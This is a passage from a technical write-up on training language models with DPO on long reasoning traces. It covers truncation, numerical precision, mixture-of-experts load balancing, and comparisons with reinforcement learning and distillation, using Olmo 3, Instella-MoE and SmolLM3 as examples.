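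### Packing and splitting sequences

GPUs process responses in rectangular batches, so the simplest code pads each response to the length of the longest. If a batch contains one trace of 4,000 tokens and one of 12,000, a third of it is padding. Packing puts responses end to end instead. It needs a mask that stops each response from attending to the others, since otherwise the model could attend to the chosen trace while scoring the rejected one. The code must also sum the log-likelihood of each response separately.

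When a sequence is too long for one GPU, context parallelism splits it among several. Ettinger and colleagues used this when they extended Olmo 3's context to 65,536 tokens, with eight GPUs each processing about 8,000 tokens of every sequence. The GPUs have to exchange information to compute attention, which takes more computation as sequences get longer. Throughput for the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 4,000 tokens per second per GPU, from 8,500 in the previous stage, which used sequences of 8,192 tokens.

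Context parallelism splits each sequence among GPUs. In DPO, each GPU would then hold only part of a response's log-ratio, so the GPUs would have to add up their parts before applying the logistic function. Ai2's *OLMo-core Sharding and Parallelism* stated in April 2026 that Open Instruct did not yet support context parallelism for DPO. It did support tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer among GPUs. Memory may be one reason Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was limited to 8,000 tokens in its preference stage, half the limit for the smaller model.

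### What to do with traces over the limit

Training code can shorten a trace that exceeds the length limit or drop the whole pair. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) generally truncates sequences from the right, but for the OLMo 2 preference data it keeps only pairs in which both sequences are under 2,048 tokens.

Cutting a trace from the right removes its end, including the answer and the end-of-response marker. If both answers are cut, the preference label refers to text that the loss doesn't cover. If only the chosen trace is cut, the end marker appears only in the rejected response, so training lowers the probability of stopping there. If only the rejected trace is cut, training favours finishing, which is less harmful but may have little to do with good reasoning.

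When a strong and a weak model generate the pairs, either response can be longer, so before training it is worth counting separately how many chosen and how many rejected traces exceed the length limit.

Dropping pairs that exceed the length limit avoids these difficulties but changes which problems remain in the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model whose traces Hong and colleagues shortened had originally averaged over 13,000 tokens on AIME, so an 8,000-token limit would probably remove most of those traces while keeping nearly all of the ones on grade-school problems. A pair is kept only if both traces fit, so if each has a 70% chance of fitting, independently of the other, 49% of pairs remain. The remaining pairs on hard problems tend to contain unusually short attempts.

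Generating the trace again with a higher token limit is a better solution if there is enough compute. For their SFT data, Ettinger and colleagues regenerated incomplete mathematics traces with a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, and discarded any that were still incomplete.

A low training limit does not prevent the model from improving on longer outputs. Ai2's documentation page for *Olmo-3-32B-Think-DPO* recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for generation, four times the training limit. With that allowance, the preference stage raised accuracy from 66.2% to 70.7% on AIME 2025 and from 75.8% to 81.9% on LiveCodeBench. Improvements learned from the first 8,000 tokens apparently carry over to longer traces, or at least do not harm them. Training with a higher limit might have raised accuracy further.

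### SmolLM3's preference stage

Hugging Face trained both the thinking and non-thinking modes of SmolLM3 in its preference stage. The non-thinking data came from Tülu 3, and pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B covered the same domains in thinking mode. Hugging Face chose anchored preference optimisation over plain DPO because it was more stable and gave better results in internal tests.

The model improved in mathematics, science, code, chat and instruction following, but its scores fell on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that test whether a model can find and combine information in long inputs. Hugging Face traced the decline to a stage before preference training, when the model trained on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning text. It mentions the 24,000-token limit on preference examples only as an additional factor.

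Hugging Face repaired the damage by merging models, without further training. It first averaged the weights of several checkpoints from the preference stage, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long contexts:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=0.9\,\theta_{\text{APO}}+0.1\,\theta_{\text{long}}$$

Averaging the models brought SmolLM3's RULER score back to that of the base model for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and performance on other tasks held up. Averaging works only between models with the same architecture, and usually only if they share much of their training. SmolLM3 is evidence that long-context ability needs its own test after preference training, but it is not evidence that preference training on long traces damages that ability.

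### Numerical errors in long sums

A log-ratio is a small difference between two large numbers, so calculating it requires a precise number format. At an average of −0.3 nats per token, a trace of 16,000 tokens has a log-likelihood of −4,800, and training may change it by only a few nats. Bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which most models do their calculations, can represent only multiples of 32 near −4,800, which is too coarse to measure such a change. A running total in bfloat16 would stop at −128, because the next number it can represent is −129 and adding −0.3 rounds back to −128. With 32-bit numbers, the gap between neighbouring values near −4,800 is about 0.0005.

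Even when per-token log-probabilities are summed exactly, they can differ slightly between two scoring runs, for example because the runs used different GPU code or batch layouts. The effect on the total depends largely on whether these differences tend to have the same sign. Over a 16,000-token trace, independent errors of 0.01 nats per token mostly cancel and give a typical total error of $0.01\times\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx 1.3$ nats, while a systematic difference of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 16 nats.

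Suppose the training code gives every token a log-probability 0.001 higher than the code that computed the cached reference log-probabilities. Before any training, a chosen trace of 4,000 tokens then has a log-ratio of +4, and a rejected trace of 16,000 tokens has a log-ratio of +16. At β = 0.1 the margin is −1.2, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.5. The error changes the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction.

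Length normalisation also helps here. The systematic error is 0.001 per token in both traces, so it cancels in the margin. The independent errors shrink to less than 0.001 in the margin at β = 5. The systematic error doesn't fully cancel if it differs between the two traces, which could happen if it depends on position or on the kind of text.

A simple test for such errors is to check the margins before the first update. Every margin should be zero at that point, so any other value measures the mismatch directly.

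Rounding can also erase the weight updates. At Olmo 3's learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, an optimiser such as Adam changes each weight by at most roughly that amount per step. A bfloat16 weight of 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012, some 1,500 times larger, so the update would be lost unless small changes accumulate in a 32-bit copy of the weights. Even if all of the roughly 1,170 updates pushed such a weight in the same direction, they would move it by less than half of one jump.

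### When load balancing undid the training: Instella-MoE

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the chip company AMD. It has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. In each of its 26 mixture-of-experts layers, the router picks 6 of 64 experts for each token, and two further experts process every token.

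After supervised fine-tuning, one model was trained with DPO on the preference data from Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter thinking model. Training converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than it had before DPO. The same recipe did not lower the scores of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

They suspected load balancing, which stops the router from overusing a few experts. Instella-MoE does this in two ways. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts, and after every step this bias goes up for underused experts and down for overused ones. A small auxiliary loss also penalises uneven use. Both had settings meant for pretraining and SFT, where learning rates are much higher than in DPO.

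The size of the updates makes this explanation plausible. The biases move by 0.001 per step. In pretraining, the peak learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁴, so a bias moved about 2.5 times as far per step as an ordinary weight could. In DPO, the learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸, so a bias could move 12,500 times as far. Over about 440 updates, it could shift by as much as 0.44, enough to reorder the experts if their scores lie between 0 and 1. The preference loss would have hardly changed the weights over the same updates.

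Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing two DPO runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on, and measuring how far each run's choice of experts had moved from the SFT model's.

| Measure, averaged over layers | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose top expert changed | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap between the two sets of six experts | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 0.42 means about 3.5 of the six experts stayed the same, and 0.94 means about 5.8 did.

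With load balancing off, DPO raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, from 40.9 to 46.8, and LiveCodeBench, from 48.7 to 53.4. IFEval fell from 81.5 to 77.1, much as it did in Olmo 3. The report gives no scores for the failed run, so the size of the damage is unknown. Both balancing mechanisms were switched off together, so it is also unclear whether the biases, the auxiliary loss or both caused the damage.

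A change in which experts the router chooses also distorts the DPO loss, because it alters the log-probabilities of many tokens for reasons unrelated to the preference, and the log-ratio includes these changes. Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning stage had a related problem, because the software that generated responses and the software that trained on them could route the same token to different experts. The researchers recorded the experts used during generation and reused them in training. The same method could in principle keep the experts fixed between the reference scores and the model in training, but it would also stop the router from adapting.

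### Published settings

The table compares the preference stages of Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and SmolLM3. The number of updates follows from the number of pairs, the passes over the data and the batch size.

| Setting | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B | Instella-MoE | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Length-normalised DPO | Length-normalised DPO | DPO | APO |
| β | 5 | 5 | 5 | Not given |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Not given |
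| Maximum length | 16K | 8K | 16,384 | 24K |
| Pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | Not given |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Not given |
| Pairs per batch | 128 | 128 | 256 | Not given |
| Updates | About 1,170 | About 1,560 | About 440 | – |

Instella-MoE's β of 5 suggests that it also used the length-normalised loss, since summed log-ratios normally need a much smaller β. Its learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ matches Olmo 3 7B's, but this is only weak evidence that the rate is the best choice, because Instella-MoE also used Olmo 3's data and probably started from its recipe. This rate is 625 times lower than Olmo 3 7B's peak SFT rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,250 times lower than Instella-MoE's peak of 10⁻⁴.

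### When to stop

The best number of preference pairs to train on can differ between benchmarks. In experiments on the non-thinking version of Olmo 3, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until the model had seen about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point.

Ettinger and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset size instead of taking checkpoints from one long run. The learning rate falls to zero over each run. A model trained on 75,000 pairs has finished this decline, but halfway through a run of 150,000 pairs, when a checkpoint would be taken, the learning rate is still more than half its peak. Using checkpoints takes much less compute, but their results can be a misleading guide to how well a shorter run would have done.

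Benchmark noise makes it harder to choose a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found an average standard deviation of 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.9 on IFEval, compared with 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 0.25 on MATH. The difference between two GPQA scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a one-point lead is very little evidence that one checkpoint is better. Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also favours those that scored well by chance.

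### Which curves give warning

Open Instruct logs the loss, the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, their implicit rewards, the margin, and the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. These curves are easy to misread on long traces. With length normalisation, a healthy margin may be only 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644, so the loss barely falls from its starting value of 0.693 even though the model is learning. With summed log-ratios, the loss on long pairs can drop almost to zero within a few updates because most of the pairs have saturated, which is easy to mistake for success.

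The chosen response's implicit reward is hard to interpret until it is converted to a change in log-probability per token. With length normalisation and β = 5, a reward of −0.05 corresponds to an average fall of 0.01 nats per token relative to the reference model.

The next table lists signs of trouble, including some from measurements that need extra code.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause |
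|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first update | Not close to zero | Cached scores don't match the text or the training code |
| Chosen log-likelihood per token | Falls steadily | Likelihood displacement |
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Near 100% early on, with no gain on benchmarks | The pairs are too easy or contain a shortcut |
| Loss on held-out pairs | Rises while the training loss falls | The model is memorising its training pairs |
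| New samples that reach the length limit | Become more common | Chosen traces without endings, or a learned preference for length |
| Choice of experts, compared with the starting model | Changes for many tokens | Load balancing is still on |

If held-out pairs come from the same two models as the training pairs, they contain the same shortcuts, so the held-out loss can fall even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve. Instella-MoE's first DPO run likewise converged while its accuracy fell. Detecting such failures requires generating new responses and checking them, which takes a lot of compute when traces are long. Ettinger and colleagues used 10 to 20% of their compute on evaluation while developing the recipe for their 7-billion-parameter model.

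## When is DPO worth using beside reinforcement learning and distillation?

DPO is most useful as a low-compute stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, especially for chat and other tasks whose answers a program can't check. On Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, DPO alone raised scores slightly more than reinforcement learning alone, and using both raised them most. But a second group measured a much smaller gain from DPO on the same model, and prominent 2026 recipes rely mainly on reinforcement learning and on distillation from several teachers.

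### What each method learns from

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's traces | Usually a stronger model | Every token of the teacher's text |
| DPO | Any model, usually before training | Which of two responses is better |
| RLVR | The model in training | A score for each of its own responses |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | The probability a teacher gives to each token the model wrote |

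SFT suits a student that is far behind its teacher, because it can teach reasoning patterns that the student would never produce by itself. It helps less as the student catches up, although better data can delay this. Liu and colleagues, who developed Instella-MoE, had a judge model analyse their student's errors, then retrieved 512,000 SFT examples to address them. The student averaged 74.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 72.9 with the same number of uniformly sampled examples.

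Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its current mistakes, because the usual algorithms update the model with samples it generated recently (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a book on post-training). The model isn't limited by a teacher's ability, and for mathematics the labels are usually right. But RLVR needs a way to check answers, and a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

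On-policy distillation also uses the student's own text, but gives feedback on every token. The student writes a response, the teacher scores it without generating anything, and each token gets an advantage of

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. A trace of 14,000 tokens therefore gives 14,000 numbers, whereas RLVR gives one score. The student's text also contains its own errors, so the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities how to continue after a mistake. But the teacher has to be good at the task, and its developer has to provide token probabilities.

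DPO has the fewest requirements of the three methods. It needs no checker, no sampling during training and no access to a teacher's probabilities. Under delta learning, the better response in a pair can be worse than the student's own.

### Olmo 3's comparison

Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO and RLVR on their 7-billion-parameter thinking model. They trained the same SFT model with DPO alone, 1,000 steps of RLVR alone, or DPO followed by 1,000 steps of RLVR. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and seven of the individual scores, each from a single run.

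| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

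DPO did better on code and science questions, while RLVR did better on logic puzzles and following precise instructions. Adding RLVR after DPO raised the average score by 1.4 points, nearly half of which came from IFEval.

The 0.8-point gap between DPO and RLVR is probably too large to be evaluation noise. If AIME 2025 is about as noisy as AIME 2024, the variation that Ettinger and colleagues measured in repeated evaluations implies an error of about 0.3 points in the difference between two such averages. But that error doesn't include the variation between training runs, which they didn't measure here.

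The comparison also involves different training data, not just different losses. DPO used traces from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model, while RLVR used the student's own attempts. RLVR may also have needed more than 1,000 steps to reach its best result, since their 32-billion-parameter model was still improving after 2,300.

Whether reinforcement learning started from the SFT or the DPO model mattered least on skills that it trained directly. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, runs from the two models ended at similar scores. On AIME 2025, the run from the SFT model came close to the DPO model. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did not improve, the DPO model kept its lead.

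### A second measurement of the same model

Liu and colleagues evaluated the released Olmo 3 checkpoints for comparison with their own model. The table averages the 12 benchmarks that both groups used. The last column gives scores for the finished model, after reinforcement learning and, for Instella-MoE, distillation.

| Model | Evaluated by | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Ettinger and colleagues | 70.4 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
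| Olmo 3 7B | Liu and colleagues | 69.3 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ettinger and colleagues | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Instella-MoE | Liu and colleagues | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 |

Two groups evaluated the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, and one found that DPO added 2.3 points while the other found 0.5. They disagreed most on AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose by 6.7 points in one evaluation and fell by 1.5 in the other. On AIME 2024, the gain was 5.0 points in one and 0.1 in the other. The groups probably used different versions of LiveCodeBench, since their LiveCodeBench scores differ by about 25 points, but that can't explain the differences on AlpacaEval 2 and AIME.

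Both groups found that the final stage, reinforcement learning, added about two points, so its benefit seems robust to the evaluation method. The benefit of DPO depends more on details such as prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction, though all four averages rose after it.

### What pass@k adds

An average score hides whether a model can now solve new problems or has just become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Pass@k helps to separate the two. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

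$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model has a pass@32 of almost 100%, while the second stays at 50%.

Ettinger and colleagues plotted pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 for $k$ up to 32, and the DPO model scored higher than the SFT model throughout. This is a little surprising, because the DPO model also had lower entropy, meaning it concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. Less varied attempts often make a rare solution harder to find.

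A higher pass@k should help the reinforcement learning that follows. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success 8% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, this rises to 34%. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLVR can, under some conditions, turn a high pass@k into a high pass@1, and suggest that the DPO model is therefore a better starting point.

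They describe the result as an expansion of what the model can solve, but more cautiously, some solutions became less rare. Raising $p$ from 1% to 5% raises pass@32 from 28% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Each AIME also has only 30 problems. The plot doesn't include a model trained with RLVR alone, so it can't show that DPO is better than RLVR in this respect.

### What reinforcement learning costs

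Reinforcement learning on long traces uses most of its compute to generate them. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them, with eight GPUs in each machine. They estimate that generation took about 5 times as much compute as training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it took about 14 times as much. In one representative run, training took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each step.

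DPO avoids this cost during training because the responses already exist. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run, so one run took at most 1,152 GPU-hours. After the first release, Olmo 3's developers continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $226,000, compared with at most about $2,300 for one DPO run. Generating the DPO pairs costs extra, but many runs can share them. Instella-MoE's developers, for example, reused the pairs from Olmo 3.

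The extra spending on reinforcement learning did buy something:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | First RL run | Extended RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The extended reinforcement learning run raised the score by 20 points on IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions with constraints that programs can check. Nothing suggests that a longer DPO run would have done the same. More DPO data eventually stopped helping on some benchmarks, whereas the reinforcement learning run ended only because compute ran out. DPO gives more improvement per GPU-hour at first, but reinforcement learning can make use of much more compute.

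Better software also reduces the difference in cost. The first reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days. With newer infrastructure, Ettinger and colleagues repeated it in six days and got similar performance. One of the main changes let the machines that generate responses load new weights without stopping.

### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is a compromise between DPO on fixed pairs and reinforcement learning. It uses the current model to generate new pairs at the start of each round, but these become stale as the model changes during the round.

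*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently achieved higher win rates than DPO on fixed pairs. It also reports that a separately trained preference model classified new samples more accurately than the DPO-trained model's own implicit reward. For mathematics, a program that checks answers can label the samples instead. For chat, each round takes more work because it needs new judgements as well as new responses.

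Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, tested iterative DPO as a substitute for reinforcement learning. Their model averaged 48.2, compared with 48.8, 47.7 and 47.0 for three models trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods, and its training fitted on a single 80 GB GPU. This suggests that fresh samples and checked answers can provide most of the benefit of reinforcement learning without its added complexity. However, the comparison did not hold compute equal, and the gaps between the four models are too small to rank them reliably.

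Iterative DPO doesn't necessarily need fewer samples than GRPO. If it draws eight responses per prompt and keeps one pair, it generates as much text as GRPO with groups of eight, then trains on a quarter of it. The savings come from a simpler system. One GPU can generate a large batch, stop, and then train on it, whereas large reinforcement learning systems generate and train at the same time on separate machines and keep sending new weights between them.

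### How close GRPO is to DPO

GRPO learns from comparisons too, although its usual description hides this. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are right, and let $\hat p=k/G$. After subtracting the mean reward, each right response has an advantage of $1-\hat p$ and each wrong one has $-\hat p$. Let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average log-likelihood gradients of the right and wrong responses. Without clipping, the update is

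$$\frac1G\Big[k(1-\hat p)\,\bar g_+-(G-k)\,\hat p\,\bar g_-\Big]=\hat p(1-\hat p)\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. The factor in front then equals this standard deviation, which therefore sets the size of the update, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all pairs of a right and a wrong response. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that GRPO and DPO sum the same kind of pairwise gradient, with different positive weights.

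The likeness is closest with two samples. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, study GRPO with groups of two, where the model learns only if one response is right and the other wrong. Before clipping has any effect, the update is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{|y_+|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_-|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\right)$$

Length-normalised DPO initially weights every pair by one half, so its first update on the same pair is β times this expression.

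Two responses per group can be enough, because although the group's mean is a very poor estimate of the model's success rate, the errors average out over many groups. A right response gets an advantage of +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is also right. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-p$ for a right response and $-p$ for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect estimate of the success rate. According to Wu and colleagues, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

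Small groups are less likely to contain a rare success. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses get the same reward is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, this chance is 90% with two responses and 44% with 16, so hard problems still need many attempts, whether in one group or spread over several.

Wu and colleagues also explain why comparing two responses reduces noise. Both come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients tend to be correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the random variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 and the best scaling, the variance falls by a quarter. But this correlation may also be harmful, because it can make DPO lower the probability of a chosen response.

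### Where the likeness ends

After the first update, DPO and GRPO weight pairs differently. DPO's weight for a pair depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model on that pair. Olmo 3's version of GRPO has no reference model. It limits each update by clipping, and a problem's weight depends on how often the model currently solves it.

The larger difference is that GRPO keeps drawing new pairs. With two fresh samples, a right and a wrong response turn up together with probability $2p(1-p)$. Leaving out the division by length, the average update is therefore

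$$p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{wrong}]\Big)=\nabla_\theta\,p$$

where $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-likelihood. The equality holds because the average of $g$ over all of the model's own responses is zero. So GRPO with two samples directly raises the success rate, at every stage of training. DPO on the model's own right and wrong answers has this property only at the start. Later, its pairs may still penalise a mistake that the model no longer makes, and they contain none of the mistakes it has since picked up.

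This difference is a matter of degree, because large reinforcement learning systems also train on slightly old samples. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, show that a close relative of GRPO has a natural interpretation that doesn't require fresh samples. They recommend limiting how far each update moves the model and actively choosing the training data. DPO already does the first with β, and filtering preference pairs is a simple form of the second.

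### Recipes with and without DPO

Developers of reasoning models have skipped almost every training stage at some point. OpenThoughts3 and s1, two open projects from 2025, used only SFT. SmolLM3 added preference training but no reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1 used SFT and reinforcement learning without DPO. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Two other recipes from 2025, Light-R1 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, also applied DPO to long traces. These models differ in size, data and starting point, so comparing their final scores reveals little about DPO. Comparing the same model's scores before and after a stage gives better evidence.

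In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before. In the newer approach, developers first train a shared SFT model, then train separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and code, and finally combine the specialists' skills in one model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced MOPD, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the models that have since used it.

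Reinforcement learning for one skill can damage others, a common problem that MOPD addresses. Instella-MoE is a well-documented example. Liu and colleagues trained the DPO model with reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone, and the resulting specialist followed instructions better but was worse at mathematics. They then went back to the DPO model and trained it on its own responses with two teachers. The specialist scored responses to instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the DPO model scored the rest.

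| Model | Average of 11 | IFEval | AIME 2025 | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.0 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 94.9 | 53.4 |
| Instruction specialist | 74.0 | 84.1 | 65.2 | 92.1 | 51.5 |
| After MOPD | 75.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 94.8 | 54.3 |

The student starts as a copy of the DPO model, so its predictions match the teacher's on general prompts and the advantages begin near zero. If training on instructions changes how the student does mathematics, the advantages move away from zero and push the student back towards the teacher. The final model kept most of the specialist's gain on IFEval without its losses in mathematics.

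DPO can still be useful in such a pipeline because it can help produce one of the teachers. Instella-MoE doesn't show that DPO is necessary, since the ablation has no run that replaces the DPO model with the SFT model. The specialist recipe in Lambert's talk goes from SFT to reinforcement learning to MOPD, with no separate DPO stage.

Resources also explain some of the variety. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Individual attempts have also become longer. In one day of a Microsoft AI training run, the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 turns. Lambert warns that complete post-training at this scale is quickly becoming impractical for groups with fewer resources. DPO is still practical for them,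 particularly when somebody else has already published the preference pairs.

### Which tasks favour a DPO stage?

The case for DPO is strongest for open-ended chat. In the developers' own evaluations, DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 6.7 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.5 for Olmo 3 32B and 5.9 for Instella-MoE. On Instella-MoE, this benchmark accounts for almost half of DPO's total gain. The second evaluation of Olmo 3 7B is again the exception, with a lower score after DPO. AlpacaEval also uses a model as the judge, so a higher score may partly reflect the judge's bias toward certain styles.

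Reinforcement learning can also train on chat, with a judge model's score as the reward. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, using Qwen3 32B as the judge. This prevented the drop in AlpacaEval scores that they saw when training on precise instructions alone. But during the extended run, the 32-billion-parameter model lost all of its AlpacaEval gain from DPO. Developers who want to keep such gains should test for them throughout reinforcement learning. Using the DPO model as a teacher may help, since Instella-MoE lost only one point on AlpacaEval 2 between DPO and the final model.

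For mathematics and code, DPO looks worthwhile when the budget for reinforcement learning is small, or when the model succeeds too rarely to learn much from its own attempts. With a large budget and a reliable checker, reinforcement learning may make up most of the difference without DPO, as it did on OMEGA. DPO also raised scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, by 1.9 to 3.3 points in the three developer evaluations, but GPQA is noisy.

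Following precise instructions is the clearest case for reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the model followed them and DPO lowered scores on this task in all three thinking models. The drop may be due more to the preference pairs than to the DPO loss function. In the versions of Olmo 3 that don't think before answering, DPO with a different set of pairs raised IFBench scores from 27.4 to 29.3 at 7 billion parameters and from 29.7 to 36.3 at 32 billion.

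If a stronger teacher's token probabilities are available, on-policy distillation is a serious alternative to DPO, even for tasks that no program can check. It corrects the student's own text token by token, whereas a preference pair records only which of two long traces is better. DPO is more practical when the teacher's developer provides only text, or when no available teacher is better than the student.
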